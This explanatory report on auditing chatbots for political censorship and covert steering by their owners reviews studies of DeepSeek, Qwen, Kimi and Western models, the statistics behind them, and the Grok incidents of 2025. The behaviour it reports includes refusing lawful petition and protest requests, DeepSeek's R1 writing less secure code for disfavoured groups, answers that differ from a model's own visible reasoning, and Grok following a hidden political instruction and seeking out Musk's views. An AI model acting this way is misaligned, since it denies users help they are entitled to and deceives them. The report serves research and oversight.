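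A chatbot is easier to test than a feed because a tester can ask the same question hundreds of times, change one detail and compare the answers, with no viewing history to complicate the result. The hard part is making sure that nothing else changes. In February and March 2025, *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* tested DeepSeek's R1 in Chinese, through the company's own servers, on 646 topics that the Chinese authorities had censored. Twelve topics produced an error or a blank reply. For another 72, about 11 percent, R1's reasoning mentioned the topic but its answer contained none of the topic's keywords. None of the 20 comparison topics, such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II, produced either result.

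Twenty topics make a weak comparison group. If R1 dropped the topic from 11 percent of its answers regardless of subject, a set of 20 would still include no such answers about one time in ten. The wording also differed, since the sensitive prompts asked about an issue "in China" and the comparison prompts named no country.

### Five comparisons

Later studies controlled more tightly what they changed. Most of them made one of five comparisons.

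| What the tester changes | What stays the same | What could cause a difference besides steering |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the question | Model, host, meaning of the question | Different training text in each language |
| Country asked about | Model, host, language, rest of the request | Real differences between countries, such as the risks of protesting |
| User's stated identity or location | Model, host, task | Associations that the model picked up from its training text |
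| Company hosting the model | Question and, in principle, weights | A different version, ordinary safety filters, other settings |
| Company that made the model | Question, language | Everything else about how the companies built their models |

Changing the host is the best way to find where a slant in the answers comes from. If the answers change when another company runs the same published weights, the cause is probably the owner's system prompt, retrieval or filters.

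Changing the language, country or user shows who gets different answers, but not which part of the system causes the difference. Comparing models from different makers can identify an unusual model, but reveals little about why it is unusual, because the training data, post-training and settings all change at once.

### Measuring a model against its peers

Political questions rarely have an agreed correct answer against which to measure bias. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) therefore measure how far a model's answers depart from those of other companies' models. They assume that rival companies are unlikely to share the same private policy, but not that the other models are unbiased.

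They compared eight systems built on six companies' models. They tested R1 on both DeepSeek's own service and Amazon's, and Meta's Llama 4 both as Meta's own chatbot and as the open model on Amazon's service. The other systems were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Mistral Large, Cohere Command R+ and Jamba 1.5 Large. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China, 100 on subjects sensitive in the United States, and 50 about Meta.

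Their first measure uses an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine distance between two lists is zero when they point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. For each question, the researchers average the distances between the target's answer and the seven other answers. They then average over all the questions:

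distance on one question = (distance to peer 1 + … + distance to peer 7) ÷ 7

mean deviation = sum of the distances on all questions ÷ number of questions

If an answer lies 0.02 from three peers and 0.06 from the other four, its distance on that question is about 0.043. The number means nothing by itself, so the researchers compare the target's mean distance with the mean for its peers, using a one-sided Welch's t-test, which does not assume that both groups vary equally. They count a gap as significant if the p-value is below 0.05, meaning a gap at least that large would arise less than 5 percent of the time if the target did not really deviate more than its peers.

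A model with an unusual writing style would also score highly on this measure. The second measure therefore uses two other models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, as judges. They rate each answer on a scale that runs from factual to openly censored, taking account of refusals, evasion and slanted framing. For each question, the researchers subtract the median rating of the peers from the target's rating, and the median of those differences is the target's score:

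difference on one question = target's rating − median of the peers' ratings

median deviation = median of the differences on all questions

If R1 gets an 8 and the median for its peers is 2, the difference is 6. The researchers use medians because the ratings only rank the answers, so the step from 2 to 3 may not equal the step from 7 to 8.

They test this score with a bootstrap. A program draws a new set of questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates how far the target's score exceeds its peers' scores. It does this 20,000 times. If the excess almost never disappears, the result does not depend on a few lucky questions.

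The American questions are a control. A model that is cautious about all politics, or just writes differently from the others, should stand out on those questions too.

### The same model on different servers

| System and subject | Mean distance: system / peers | Judges' median deviation beyond that of peers (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| R1 on DeepSeek's service, China | 0.056 / 0.023 | 6 to 7 |
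| R1 on Amazon's service, China | 0.029 / 0.032 | None |
| R1 on DeepSeek's service, United States | 0.030 / 0.028 | 0 |
| R1 on Amazon's service, United States | 0.027 / 0.029 | 0 |
| Meta's chatbot, Meta | 0.052 / 0.027 | 2.5 to 2.75 |
| Open Llama 4, Meta | 0.030 / 0.034 | 0 |

On DeepSeek's own service, R1 stood out on questions about China but not on questions about the United States. The judges reached the same conclusion on all four rating scales the researchers tried. On Amazon's service, R1 did not stand out on either subject. Meta's chatbot showed a smaller but clear deviation on questions about Meta, while the open Llama 4 showed none.

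These results suggest that both companies add restrictions when they serve their own models. DeepSeek's weights also contain some restrictions. When CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, ran the published weights itself, R1 still refused many requests that mentioned Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. The two services may also have run different weights under the name R1. DeepSeek released an updated version, R1-0528, which NIST's testers found to be the most censored Chinese model they had examined. A tester would need to confirm which version each service ran before attributing a difference to the host.

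Arbabi and Kerschbaum also ran the distance measure with each of the eight systems as the target, for 24 tests in all. Besides the two expected results, it flagged Claude and Meta's chatbot on the American questions. Claude's p-value was below one in ten million, yet neither judge found anything unusual in its answers. A tiny p-value shows that a model writes differently from its peers, but the difference may be harmless. Arbabi and Kerschbaum therefore recommend screening with the distance measure and using the judges to confirm what it flags.

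The judges' score can also miss censorship, because it is a median over all the questions. A model could completely censor 40 of 100 answers and still score zero if the other 60 were ordinary. R1's score of 6 or 7 means its typical answer about China was heavily censored. If an owner slanted answers on only a few subjects, the score would not reveal it unless the tester already suspected those subjects and tested them separately.

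Most of the peer models were Western, and the researchers acknowledge that Asian models might give a different result. The comparison would also miss a tilt that all the peers share, because no model would depart from the rest.

To test the method on a known bias, the researchers trained a small Meta model, Llama 3.1 8B, on mixtures of answers from R1 and Claude. R1's censored answers made up 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of each mixture. Both measures rose with R1's share, so the method can rank degrees of bias. The deviation was detectable after one pass through the training data. The experiment doesn't show how often the method would detect subtle steering, because R1 supplied at least a quarter of the answers in every mixture. No mixture contained only Claude's answers, so the experiment also doesn't show how much of the deviation came from the extra training itself.

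### The CAISI scores by language

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates Chinese models for the American government. In its political test, it asks a model questions and compares each answer with a list of Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points for that question. The "CCP alignment score" is the average percentage of listed points that the answers agree with. An answer that agrees with one of four points counts as 25 percent.

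TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that DeepSeek's V3.1 scored 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 percent for American models. In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, it scored about 26 percent in Chinese, much the same as R1-0528, but only 7 percent in English and very little in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions and talking points in the meantime, so Kimi's 26 percent can't be compared directly with V3.1's 12 percent. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, covered the model's abilities and cost but gave no political score.

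CAISI has an interest in the outcome. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and its tasks include looking for foreign influence and helping to maintain American leadership. When it published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". This doesn't make the figures wrong, and other researchers can check them with their own questions because the weights of these Chinese models are public. But the scores don't show that American models are neutral, because they count only Chinese talking points, and an American model that repeated its own government's line would score zero.

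A low score could also reflect a refusal rather than an honest answer, because a model that declined to answer would apparently count as agreeing with no talking points under CAISI's definition.

A model can answer differently in different languages without its owner causing the difference. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that describe images, using 200 images on sensitive subjects and a smaller set of questions without images. Asking in Chinese roughly tripled the odds that an answer would favour the Chinese government's account. If 5 percent of a model's English answers favoured that account, for example, about 14 percent of its Chinese answers would. The effect appeared in every model, including two from Meta and the French company Mistral.

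V3.1's rise from 5 to 12 percent is slightly smaller than that, so it is not evidence of steering by DeepSeek on its own. The American models in CAISI's test stayed at 2 to 3 percent, which counts more against DeepSeek. Yang and colleagues also found that Chinese models favoured the official account 1.6 to 3.2 times as often as the other two did, depending on which model judged the answers.

Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in Chinese and English, and found the opposite pattern in some Chinese models. DeepSeek's chat model passed five in Chinese but only one in English. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 each passed one fewer in English than in Chinese. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, concluded that the companies might have optimised their models to spread Beijing's position to English speakers.

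Ten questions are too few to support that conclusion. Suppose the DeepSeek model's results differed between languages on only four questions, and were worse in English on all four. If language made no difference, each of those four would be equally likely to favor either language, and all four would favor the same one one time in eight. The gaps for Qwen and Kimi are only one question each. To pass, an answer also had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty, which is the point in dispute, so the test measures agreement with one side.

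### Swapping the country

A model that refuses to help organise a petition in Beijing may refuse to help with petitions anywhere. To test this, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote 216 requests on 18 policy topics. In each request, a citizen asked for help with something peaceful and lawful, such as organising a petition or writing alone about a policy. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and invented towns such as Kingsport and Fairhaven. The versions differed only in the names of the cities and the government.

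| Share of English requests refused | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi, for example, gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but refused to help with the same petition for Chinese cities, pointing the user to official channels instead. The Chinese models treated the invented towns almost like the foreign cities, so a general reaction to place names can't explain the difference.

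Part of the gap may have an innocent explanation, because American models also refused more often when the request concerned China. A protest organiser runs a greater risk in Beijing than in Lyon, so a model that refuses risky requests to protect its users would refuse more often about China, whatever its maker's politics. The increase was about 23 percentage points for American models and 62 for Chinese models. If user protection explains the whole American increase and affects Chinese models equally, 39 points remain unexplained. The study could not test this explanation directly because all the foreign countries in it were democracies. A version with requests about Vietnam or Iran would help test it.

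The Chinese models also refused requests to mobilise other people more often (59.7 percent) than requests to express an opinion (32.6 percent). Even when the user wanted to rally people in support of the government, the models refused 53.7 percent of the time. Political scientists have found a similar pattern in Chinese censorship of social media, which targets collective action more than criticism.

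When Liu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, the gap between China and foreign countries shrank by 42 points, to about 20, partly because the models refused less openly. Deflections, such as sending the user to official channels without helping, rose from about 2 percent of answers in English to 23 percent in Chinese. Counting these as failures to help widened the Chinese-language gap, but it was still smaller than the English one. A tester who counted only refusals in one language would have seriously misjudged the effect in the other.

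### Telling the model who the user is

For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), CrowdStrike researchers gave R1 the same 50 programming tasks, such as connecting to a database, while varying whom the code was for. They described the customer in the system prompt, for example "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They tried 121 combinations of customer and place, including one with neither, and ran each task five times with each combination, which produced 30,250 answers per model. Because they ran the published weights, filters on DeepSeek's servers could not have affected the results.

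Another model rated the security of each answer from 1 to 5. A person checked 85 of the answers and found that that model had correctly identified whether the code was vulnerable 91 percent of the time.

When the prompt had no added phrase, 19 percent of R1's answers contained vulnerable code, close to the 16 percent that Lawfare reports for a Western open model. The figure rose to 27.2 percent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong also led to significantly less secure code. CrowdStrike's first results, from September 2025, had sounded more dramatic. A headline collected in OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) included the phrase "nearly twice as many flaws".

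R1 refused outright to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, while Western models almost always complied. R1's reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the code, but its answer was a one-line refusal.

The evidence for the refusals is stronger than the evidence for the insecure code. Each combination produced 250 answers. If the baseline of 19 percent also rests on 250, a rise to 27.2 percent has a p-value of about 0.03. That looks significant on its own, but among 120 comparisons with the baseline, about six would have p-values below 0.05 by chance. The 250 answers also came from only 50 different tasks. But chance would not favour politically sensitive names, so the effects for Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong together make the finding more credible than any single percentage does.

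CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not train R1 to write insecure code for these groups. It suggests that training R1 to follow China's content rules gave the groups' names negative associations, which then affected unrelated tasks. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment. The September headline also listed the Islamic State among the affected groups. Many other governments also oppose the Islamic State, so that result fits a general negative association better than a plan to sabotage China's critics. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause. It also sells security products, so it benefits from concern about insecure code.

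If the explanation is right, the insecure code is an accident and does not count as covert steering, even though it harms the groups that a hostile owner would target. The test also covers only the customer details given in the prompt. Checking whether a service changes its answers based on the user's real location would require a different test, using connections from the countries concerned.

### Comparing makers

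Most claims about "Chinese models" rest on comparing a few Chinese products with a few American ones. Liu and colleagues showed how fragile such comparisons can be. They compared refusals of harmful political requests with refusals of equally harmful non-political ones. The difference between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests. But there are 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, and about a quarter of them gave a gap at least that large. Without GPT-4o and Gemini, the gap disappeared. Asking more questions would not have solved this problem, because the study had only eight models.

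*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) reports a much larger screen, of 46 models. It paired each of 32 questions about China with a similar question about another country. For example, a question about Tiananmen Square was paired with one about Kent State, where American soldiers shot student protesters in 1970. Each model's score is the percentage of China questions it censored minus the percentage of counterparts it censored.

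Of the 38 models that returned usable answers, four scored above 20 points. Baidu's ERNIE and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B both scored 74, Amazon's Nova 38, and a model from the Chinese company Meituan 21. Another four scored between 10 and 20, including DeepSeek's V3.1. Twenty-nine were within 10 points of zero, including all the leading American models. A Chinese maker was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a high score. Frank suggests that Nova's result may come from its training data. Amazon's own interests would not easily explain it.

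An earlier round with only eight questions of each kind had given very different results:

| Model | Score with 8 questions | Score with 32 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot Kimi K2 | +88 | +9 |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025 version) | +75 | −3 |
| MiniMax | +61 | 0 |
| Baidu ERNIE | −50 | +74 |

The score is based on eight questions, so one changed answer moves it by 12.5 points. Anyone who had published the first-round results would have accused three companies based on noise and reported that ERNIE censored the West.

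Frank excluded eight models because they returned too many errors. This may have removed some of the most heavily censored services, since a filter that blocks a question can look like a technical fault. For example, DeepSeek's servers returned the error "Content Exists Risk" for some prompts in the early 2025 audit. Liu and colleagues counted such blocks as refusals, which is safer when the error message identifies a content filter.

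*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) uses a different control. It tested 17 models by asking them to write social media posts promoting various claims. Because some models avoid political posts altogether, it compared accurate claims that were critical of China with similar but harmless claims. Every Chinese model except Z.ai's GLM 5.2 complied 55 to 78 percentage points less often with the critical claims. An earlier GLM model also showed no bias against China questions in Frank's screen, where it scored −10.

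Counting refusals may be becoming a less reliable way to measure censorship. Frank asked four Qwen models 16 sensitive questions in Chinese and had a judge rate from 1 to 5 how closely their answers followed the Communist Party's line. Qwen3, from April 2025, refused four questions and averaged 4.83 on the rest. Two Qwen3.5 models from February 2026 refused none and averaged 5, so a test that counted only refusals would have rated them the least censored. The judge probably exaggerated the slant, since a human reader agreed with only 14 of the 43 "evasive" labels it gave in another set of answers. Yang and colleagues found the same shift from refusal to slanted answers in Qwen's image models.

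### How many questions a test needs

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model repeats a government's talking points more often in Chinese than in English. If p₁ and p₂ are the true rates in the two languages, the number of questions needed in each is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The figure of 7.85 is based on two common choices, 80 percent power (an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size) and a 5 percent significance level (a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if there is no difference).

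For rates of 5 and 12 percent, the sum in brackets is 0.0475 + 0.1056 = 0.1531. Multiplying by 7.85 and dividing by 0.07² gives about 245 questions per language. For rates of 5 and 6 percent, the sum is 0.1039 and the divisor is 0.01², so the tester needs about 8,150 questions per language. Detecting a difference one seventh the size therefore takes about 33 times as many questions.

With 32 questions per group, as in Frank's screen, a test can reliably detect a rise from 5 percent to roughly 30 percent. With 100, it can detect a rise to about 17 percent. These tests can find heavy censorship, but an owner with hundreds of millions of users might be satisfied with a shift of one or two points. Even a test with thousands of questions could miss a bias that appears only under a rare condition.

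The questions also have to be independent. Asking one question 245 times measures how consistently the model answers that question. Ten rewordings of a question about Tibet provide more evidence than one question but less than ten independent questions, because the model will tend to answer them similarly. A tester should draw questions from many separate events and people, and count repeated answers to the same question as a single observation.

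Testing many topics also produces false alarms. If a regulator tests 200 unrelated topics at the 5 percent level and the owner has steered none of them, about ten will still appear significant. The regulator could divide the significance level by the number of topics, which lowers it to 0.025 percent. Detecting a rise from 5 to 12 percent would then take about 630 questions per group instead of 245, for each of the 200 topics. Keeping the 5 percent level and retesting only the flagged topics with new questions usually takes fewer questions overall. Each false alarm has a 5 percent chance of recurring, so an average of 0.5 of the original ten would be flagged again.

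## Telling deliberate steering from inherited bias

Asking more questions measures a tilt more precisely but does not show what caused it. If a chatbot praises a government more warmly in that country's language than in English, the cause may be flattering articles in the training data, raters who preferred respectful answers, or an order from an executive.

### Evidence about causes

Some companies publish both the finished chat model and its base model, which has only gone through pretraining. If the chat model's answers are slanted and the base model's are not, the slant appeared during post-training. This doesn't show that the company intended it, because raters can introduce a slant without anyone asking them to.

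If a model's training data contains a lot of text with the same slant and wording as its answers, the model probably learned the slant from that text. The slant may then be unintended, but the owner could also have chosen the text on purpose. Most companies keep their training data secret, which makes this hard to check.

The timing of a change helps distinguish deliberate steering from inherited bias because a model's weights stay the same until the company replaces them. If a bias appears overnight in a model whose weights have not changed, the cause must be something outside the weights, such as the system prompt, a filter or the web pages the model retrieves. A faulty update can also cause a sudden change, so the suddenness is evidence of an intervention but not of a political purpose.

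Outsiders can also check whether the tilt follows the owner's interests where those differ from common opinion. Nearly every chatbot will condemn a notorious dictator, so it is little evidence of steering if the owner condemns him too. It would be more suspicious if a chatbot defended an unpopular tax break worth billions to its owner while rival chatbots criticised it.

Internal instructions are the most direct evidence of intent. They include system prompts, guidance to raters and messages ordering a change. Investigators must still establish who wrote the instruction and whether the owner approved it.

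Bayes' rule shows how such evidence combines. It multiplies the odds of steering by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the owner steered the system than if it did not:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

In an invented example, steering causes one in ten unexplained tilts, so the odds of steering start at 1 to 9. The tilt appeared suddenly, which is four times as likely under steering than otherwise, and it suits the owner, which is three times as likely. If the two clues are independent, the odds rise to 12 to 9, a probability of about 57 percent. An authentic order from management, 100 times as likely under steering, would raise the probability above 99 percent.

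### State media in the training data

Waight, Yang and colleagues published the most detailed evidence of inherited bias, *State media control influences large language models*, in *Nature* in May 2026. They looked for Chinese state media in training data and then for its effects on chatbots. They started with 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched the about 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset, for long runs of words that also appeared in those articles.

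About 3.1 million documents (1.64 percent) matched, roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3 to 24 percent matched, depending on the name. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a company that excluded those sites would still collect most of this text.

The companies behind the leading chatbots do not publish their training data, so the researchers tested whether the models had memorised text from Chinese state media. They gave each model the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases correctly, at least as often as phrases typical of other Chinese web text.

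To test the effect of this material, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open Meta model that had seen little Chinese, on scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates, or ordinary Chinese web text. They gave each version the same English-language post-training. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model called China a democracy rather than an autocracy, while the version trained on the same amount of ordinary web text still called it autocratic. The effect therefore came partly from the state's scripts and not just from the Chinese language.

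Waight and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 identical questions in Chinese and English to see whether commercial models showed the same pattern. Nine research assistants compared the translated answers without knowing the original language of each. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to the government 75.3 percent of the time. For other questions, the figure was about 50 percent, as chance would predict. When other models did the judging, the figure for China ranged from 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet to 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. Questions from real users gave similar results. Across 37 countries whose language is spoken mainly within their borders, models also tended to favour the government more in the local language when the country's press was less free.

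This evidence doesn't prove that state media caused the slant in GPT-3.5 or Claude, because only OpenAI and Anthropic can retrain those models without state media in the data. Chinese-language text may also favour the government for other reasons. But deliberate steering by the owners is a poor explanation, because neither company offers its chatbot in mainland China or has an obvious reason to praise Xi Jinping to people who write in Chinese.

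The researchers think the influence on chatbots has so far been unintentional. Chinese officials wrote the scripts to persuade readers, and most of the articles probably had no other purpose. If a government began publishing text to influence chatbots, it would be manipulating them deliberately, but as an outsider rather than as the system's owner. Unintentionally inherited bias could also explain part of why DeepSeek's CAISI score rose when the questions were in Chinese.

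### Before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent (2026) concluded in *It's the Humans, Not the Data* that geopolitical bias arises in post-training, which seems to contradict the Nature study. They compared the base and chat versions of seven small open models, one each from Meta, Google, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baichuan, 01.AI and Zhipu.

Each model read short accounts of disputes between two countries. In one, a country shoots down a foreign military aircraft that has entered its airspace. The model had to choose which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. Bladon and Bent also swapped the countries' roles and the order of their names. A model that really prefers one country should change its answer when the question changes from "more" to "less", so they kept only the 31 of 79 scenarios in which most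 models did this.

They measured preference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing China over the other country. Zero is neutral, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and +2.91 means about 18 to 1.

| Chinese model, asked in English | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Zhipu GLM 4 | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 |
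| 01.AI Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 |

All three Western models moved away from China after post-training, by 0.72 to 2.04. Three of the four Chinese models moved towards it, so six of the seven moved in the direction associated with their maker's country. If each model were equally likely to move either way, a split at least that uneven would occur one time in eight. A test that also uses the size of the changes gives stronger evidence (p = 0.03).

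Two of the six are doubtful, because GLM's base version behaved as though it had already received some post-training and Mistral's almost never chose either answer. Without these two, the pattern holds in four of five models. Only Qwen ended with a clear preference for China, and that preference depended on the format. When Qwen wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing, its choices split almost evenly, although the underlying probabilities still favoured China.

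The conflict with the Nature study is smaller than it looks because Waight and colleagues mainly compared languages, while Bladon and Bent mainly compared stages of training. Bladon and Bent found that every base model favoured China slightly more in Chinese than in English, by an average of 0.32, and that post-training did not reliably widen that gap. The difference between languages may therefore come largely from the training text, while post-training has more effect on a model's overall preference.

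A bias that first appears in post-training deserves more suspicion than one already present in the base model, because post-training sets an assistant's habits. But Bladon and Bent could not tell whether any company had intended to create a national preference or had produced one as a side effect of training the model to be helpful or cautious.

Some of Qwen's results suggest that its preference for China is an unintended side effect. Qwen also favoured Zhaodong, an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name that neither Alibaba nor Beijing has any interest in promoting, and was biased against the invented Bretherland. Its preference for China was about as strong in disputes over subjects such as trade and espionage as in more politically charged ones, though a company following orders from Beijing would have had more reason to concentrate on the government's priorities. However, the scenarios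 left out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang, where a deliberate instruction would be most likely.

### Tilts shared by different owners

If models from competing companies in several countries share a tilt, an order from one owner cannot explain it. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, looked for such tilts using about 1.9 billion data points. They tested 16 models in English, Russian and Chinese. The models came from four families, developed in the United States, China, Canada and France.

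The researchers' test swaps one name in a sentence whose meaning determines the answer. One sentence says that a country announced an ambitious policy but its funding claims collapsed when partners checked them, and the model must judge whether the country is credible. The correct answer is "not credible" whether the country is Sweden or Algeria, so any change in the model's probabilities comes from the name. For each sentence, they calculated how far each name's result was from the average for all names, then averaged these differences over roughly 1,000 sentences per task. They did the same for 984 politicians and 1,200 companies.

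The models tended to favour left-wing politicians over right-wing ones, and Western and wealthier countries over poorer ones in Africa, Asia and Latin America. They also favoured Western companies and penalised defence and pharmaceutical firms. Asking in Chinese or Russian did not remove the preference for the West. A shared bias inherited from training text explains this pattern more easily than separate decisions by American, Chinese, Canadian and French developers. An Alibaba model that favours Western countries also serves neither Alibaba's interests nor the Chinese government's.

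*Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar mismatch using votes in the United Nations General Assembly. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, the United States was furthest from the positions of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet. DeepSeek was closest to France, not China. The models were not shown how countries had voted or told to represent any country, so they may simply have responded favorably to the humanitarian language common in UN resolutions.

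The entity audit also found that instruction tuning, a form of post-training, reduced bias, whereas Bladon and Bent found that post-training increased it. The tasks may explain the difference. In the entity audit, each sentence contained the evidence for a correct answer, and a model that learns to follow instructions may rely more on that evidence. The airspace dispute had no correct answer, so a preference could influence the response more.

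A tilt found in many owners' models is therefore a better baseline than perfect neutrality. If most models favour Western companies by a similar amount, finding the same tilt in an American company's model reveals little about its owner. There is more reason to investigate a model that favours its owner's largest customer far more than other models do.

### Ten models and ten governments

*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, published by the Oversight Board in July 2026, reported a tilt for which no owner was an obvious suspect. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026. It sent questions in English from an Australian internet address to servers mostly in the United States, using cloud services with their optional safety filters switched off.

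The researchers chose five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. They compared these with Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. For each place, they asked models for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about four targets, such as the head of state and the government. They repeated every request five times and used other models to label the refusals. In a separate check, those labels matched people's judgements 97 percent of the time.

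On average, the models refused 34 percent of requests for critical material about the restrictive governments and 14 percent of those about the permissive ones. How often they refused to give an opinion did not differ significantly between the two groups. When they answered, they were more likely to say that users should support permissive governments and should not protest against restrictive ones. They usually justified the advice against protesting by citing legal or physical danger, and seldom praised those governments.

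Each refusal rate is based on up to 2,000 answers to only 40 different requests about five places. The test is therefore better evidence about these governments than about restrictive governments in general.

Some refusals included reasons. Gemini 3 Pro's cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, although the request came from Australia. Others cited a general rule against criticising named leaders, yet the same models wrote critical flyers about Donald Trump and King Charles III. The Board warned that models' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable. A model can produce a plausible rule that nobody wrote, so its explanation is not evidence of an internal instruction.

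The Board said it could not determine the cause. The possibilities it listed were biases in the training data, interactions between different kinds of safety training, deliberate restrictions, and any combination of these. The cloud services' filters are an unlikely cause because the Board had disabled them.

The companies' interests do not settle the question either. An American company has no obvious political reason to protect the Thai king, but it may want to keep selling services in Thailand. Researchers could compare Saudi Arabia, a rich market, with equally repressive countries where AI companies earn almost nothing. If the models protect both kinds of government equally, commercial pressure is a less likely explanation. Researchers could also tell the models that the user lives safely in Norway. If the models then refused less often, that would suggest the refusals were meant to protect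 users from punishment.

### Grok in May and July 2025

On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when X users asked about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Its owner, Elon Musk, was born in South Africa and had often promoted claims that white people there were being persecuted. The next day xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the prompt of Grok's account on X. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, which xAI said violated its policies. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts and review changes to them more strictly.

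The sudden start and xAI's admission rule out inherited bias. Somebody deliberately wrote an undisclosed political instruction that matched views Musk had expressed in public. Outsiders cannot tell who authorised it, because xAI did not name the person or publish the log of the change. If xAI's account is true, the case was sabotage by an insider, which resembles covert steering but lacks the owner's consent. If management approved the instruction, the case meets the full definition of covert steering.

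xAI had given a similar explanation three months earlier. It blamed an employee for the instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Two unauthorised changes in three months, both in line with the owner's views, make the explanation harder to accept, although poor internal controls could also account for them. The May change attracted attention because Grok raised the subject everywhere. An instruction that affected only answers about South Africa might have lasted much longer.

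xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Within days, users noticed that when they asked which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it searched X for Musk's posts before answering. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the behaviour and found no instruction to consult Musk in the system prompt that Grok showed him. When he asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, it ran broader searches and gave a longer answer comparing the two sides.

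xAI explained that Grok had reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own. Knowing that xAI had made it, Grok then looked for the views of Musk or the company so that it could align itself with them. xAI changed the prompt to tell Grok not to base its answers on those views.

Willison's result supports this explanation, because the searches for Musk's posts followed a question about Grok's own opinion. The July case therefore looks more like an unintended tendency to favour the owner than covert steering. Still, something in Grok's training must have led it to treat Musk's opinions as its own, and outsiders have not seen the instructions that xAI gave its raters. Users discovered the behaviour only because Grok displayed its searches, and a chatbot that hid them would have shown only an answer that agreed with its owner.

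### The FTC's proposal

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, proposed treating undisclosed steering as deception. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would apply an existing ban on deceptive business practices. President Trump had directed the agency, in an executive order of December 2025, to explain how that ban applies when state laws require companies to alter truthful AI outputs. Both commissioners voted to publish the proposal (FTC, 2026).

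Earlier FTC cases about AI mostly concerned exaggerated advertising, such as one company's claim to offer a "robot lawyer". The FTC's proposed policy statement concerns the purpose for which a company designs its system. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the proposal's reasoning that users reasonably rely on companies' explicit or implied claims that their systems are accurate and objective. A company that intentionally steers the outputs towards a different, undisclosed goal may therefore deceive users.

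The proposal distinguishes such design decisions from errors caused by the limits of the technology. Hallucinations, false statements that models make by mistake, would generally not count as deception. By the same logic, a slant that a model absorbed from state media without its maker's knowledge should not count either, but the May 2025 instruction to Grok could. The FTC would need to know which kind of case it had, and it can legally demand documents that academic testers never see.

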